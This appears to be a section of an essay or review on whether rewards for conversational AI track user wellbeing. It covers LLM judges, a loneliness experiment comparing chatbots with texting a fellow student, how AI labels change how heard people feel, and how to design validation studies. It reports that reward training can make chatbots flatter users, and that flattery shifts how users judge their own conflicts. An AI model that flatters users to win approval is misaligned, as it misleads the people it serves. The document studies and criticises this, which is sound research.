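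In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators on conversations written by professional script writers. They found that single judges were unreliable and that a trained combination of judges correlated about 30 per cent better with the human annotations. But the annotators mostly assessed whether a reply was reasonable and how closely it matched the script writer's, so a judge can predict their assessments better without measuring whether a conversation benefited anyone.

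### Loneliness and the AI label

If attentive behaviour is what people need, a chatbot designed to be attentive should relieve loneliness. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested this with 296 students in their first semester, when many have few friends nearby. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal.

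Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about nine per cent. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had based its design on the psychology of relationships. In her thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) notes that brief chats with AI have immediate benefits, so a study that stopped after the first conversation might have produced more favourable results for the chatbot.

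The result comes from students at one university over only two weeks, so it doesn't show that chatbots never relieve loneliness. A fellow student also offers more than attention, because she is going through the same first semester, may need support herself, and could become a friend.

Longer use may change how much time people spend together. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. This link may not be causal, since people who are already losing touch with their friends may turn to a companion app. In the three-week experiment on flattery, where researchers assigned the chatbots at random, time spent with others did not fall. Flattery also made no difference to general mood. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as consistent with other recent studies of similar length, including research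 on ChatGPT and emotional well-being by Phang and colleagues (2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and MIT.

How people respond to a message also depends on whether they know who wrote it. Kumar and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which readers who didn't know the source often judged language models' replies more empathic than people's. But most people felt less heard once they learned that an empathic message came from an AI (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024, *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*).

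A judge that scores only the words must give them the same score before and after the person learns who wrote them. The person's two answers also measure different things. Feeling heard at first is a reaction in the moment, while the person gives the later answer knowing who wrote the words. A developer who trains on reactions from people who have forgotten or never knew that they were talking to a program will be training on the first kind of answer.

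### Attention as evidence that someone cares

Perhaps the source matters, even when the words are just as good, because people value attentive behaviour largely as evidence of care. When a friend asks how your mother's operation went, the question shows that your friend remembered it and wanted to know. If you found out that an app had reminded your friend and written the question, you would probably value it less.

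Here is an invented example. Suppose half of your acquaintances care about you. Those who care ask a follow-up question about your news 80 per cent of the time, and the others do so 20 per cent of the time. If someone asks, the chance that she cares rises from 50 to 80 per cent:

$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{asks}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

Now suppose somebody pays all of them to ask, and both groups do so 95 per cent of the time. After a question, the chance that the person cares stays at 50 per cent. You can no longer use the questions to tell who cares, though nobody has become less caring and the questions may be as thoughtful as before.

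Rewarding a chatbot for asking questions has the same effect. A sensible user may never have taken its questions as a sign of affection, but the reward makes them weaker evidence that it has understood what she said. This part of the argument doesn't depend on whether a machine can care.

The obvious reply is that being listened to well can help people no matter who or what is listening. A good question may help someone put a half-formed thought into words, and a clear summary can sort out a muddle. Many people find keeping a diary useful, even though a diary can't care about them. Someone awake at three in the morning with no one to call may reasonably prefer talking to a program to silence. If these are the benefits that matter, rewarding models for listening well is the right aim, and the only problem is measuring how well they listen.

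These two views predict different results when people learn that a program wrote the words. Labelling a reply as AI-written makes people feel less heard, which should not happen if only listening behaviour mattered. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed that a person had written it. They rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher, and their trust in the writer's integrity 1.09 points higher, than participants who believed that an AI had written it. The students' loneliness results also fit the first view, since a random stranger reduced their loneliness more than a program built to be supportive did.

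The psychologist Nicholas Epley holds a stronger version of this view. He argues that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person, because "in the end, there's nothing there" (Fortune, 2026).

Other results support the reply. People in the three-week experiment knew they were talking to an AI, yet those with the flattering chatbot felt almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives. The AI label also didn't weaken the effect of flattery on how people judged their own conflicts. But flattery is a poor test of good listening, and although these results show that words can move people without a caring author, they don't show that people are better off for it.

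The study of empathic communication complicates the first view. People's ratings of their own empathy explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in the judge's scores for how empathically they wrote. About 87 per cent of participants thought they had shown understanding well, but the judge rated 9 per cent as having done so. Brief coaching then raised the scores considerably, presumably without making anyone more caring. If comforting someone skilfully is such poor evidence that a person cares, rewarding a chatbot for it destroys little information.

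But these participants were comforting a program for four minutes, so they had nobody to care about. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients are lenient about skill, and that noticing an intention to comfort may be enough to make them feel heard. A clumsy "I'm so sorry" from a neighbour would meet that standard, even though the judge would score it badly. By visiting, the neighbour has also made an effort for this person in particular, which a chatbot that answers anyone has not.

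People seem able to feel understood for a while without believing that anyone cares, but they get less from it when they are reminded that nobody does. It is less certain whether lasting relief from loneliness requires a caring person, because the best evidence that it does is one two-week experiment in which the human partner differed from the chatbot in many ways. If the benefit depends even partly on someone caring, a better measure of listening will not fully solve the problem. Rewards would then do the most good where sincerity matters least, for example by favouring a question that helps the user think rather than a claim to have missed her.

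### Different people and different purposes

A single reward usually reflects the average user's preferences. In the experiment with three chatbots, nearly half the participants chose one that didn't flatter them. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A model trained on everyone's combined choices would flatter those people too.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a group especially vulnerable to flattery, which a company could then protect, and didn't find one. The main effects did not depend on how strong people's friendships were, how agreeable they were or how much they already trusted AI advice. Cheng and colleagues also found that the effects held across personalities and backgrounds, but they were stronger among people who thought the source of the advice was objective. Participants often described flattering replies as fair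 or honest.

The kind of relationship may matter more than the kind of person. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand the same problem. This effect was somewhat larger for a friend or relative than for a romantic partner.

The effect of cultural differences is mostly untested. The experiments on flattery used American participants, and the loneliness study used students at a Canadian university. Countries differ a lot in their norms about when to contradict someone or whether to tell a stranger about a private problem, and in how people react to human-like chatbots. A reward calibrated on American workers may therefore train a model to follow American norms with all its users.

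What counts as good also depends on what the conversation is for. Two designers of training exercises told Lu and colleagues that they wanted a virtual character to speak in short lines that stayed true to the scenario and nudged the learner towards the lesson, which people don't look for in a friend. The designers also disliked a defensive or uncooperative tone, even when it was plausible for the character. Someone asking about a drug dose needs a correct answer above all, while someone whose father has just died may not want information. The same words can work differently even in similar conversations, since, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a phrase that comforts one person may sound patronising to another.

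A developer can partly deal with this by asking users what they want, or by using different rewards for different kinds of request. But what a user wants at the moment may be flattery, so adapting to each person doesn't remove the conflict between how users react to a reply and how it affects them later. It may make that conflict harder to notice, because each user gets a version of the chatbot that suits them.

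### What a good validation study would measure

To find out whether a reward tracks what people value, researchers should compare versions of one model that differ only in how strongly they were trained to maximize that reward. A base model, a lightly trained version and a heavily trained one would be enough to start. Testing only one trained model could miss the point where further training on the reward stops helping. A group without a chatbot would show whether any version was better than having none.

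Researchers should randomly assign each person a version of the model to use for several weeks for their usual purposes. They would record users' reactions during each chat and ask for a rating afterwards. Independent experts would also check a sample of replies for errors and flattery, which users can't be expected to spot.

Measuring people's considered judgement requires a separate session. A week or two later, participants could reread parts of their conversations with the errors marked, alongside replies that another version of the chatbot would have given, and say which they would rather have had. At the end, researchers could ask whether they were glad to have spent the time this way. People might still defend a chatbot they had grown fond of, so their answers would not be enough on their own to show what they value.

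The researchers should measure later effects that suit what the chatbot is used for, and name the most important one before they start. For a companion chatbot, it could be loneliness or satisfaction with friends. For advice about a quarrel, they could ask the other person, with everyone's consent, whether they received an apology. For factual questions, they could test what the user believes afterward.

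The study would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, the size of the drop in social satisfaction, two groups need about 390 people each:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} = 392.$$

Detecting an effect half that size would require about 1,570 people in each group. Jaques and colleagues collected about 40 ratings per chatbot, which is far too few.

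If the study uses raters or LLM judges, it should test them too. Subasic and colleagues included replies of known quality in their material, some of them light rewordings of the human reply and others chosen at random. As expected, their annotators rated the rewordings highest and the random replies lowest. A harder test would use pairs of replies that differ only slightly, because judges have to rank such pairs during training.

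The study could also test how much of the benefit comes from the words and how much from the belief that someone cares. Some participants would text a person and others a chatbot, and half of each group would believe that their partner was human. This would mean deceiving lonely people about whether anyone is there, so an ethics board might allow it only for short conversations on light subjects, with an explanation straight afterwards.

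A company could not run such a study before every release, but it could run one for each type of reward and check which quick measure best predicted the later effects. If a question asked the next morning predicted them better than a heart or a star rating, the company could use that question in its ordinary tests and repeat the long study when the model or its users had changed a lot.
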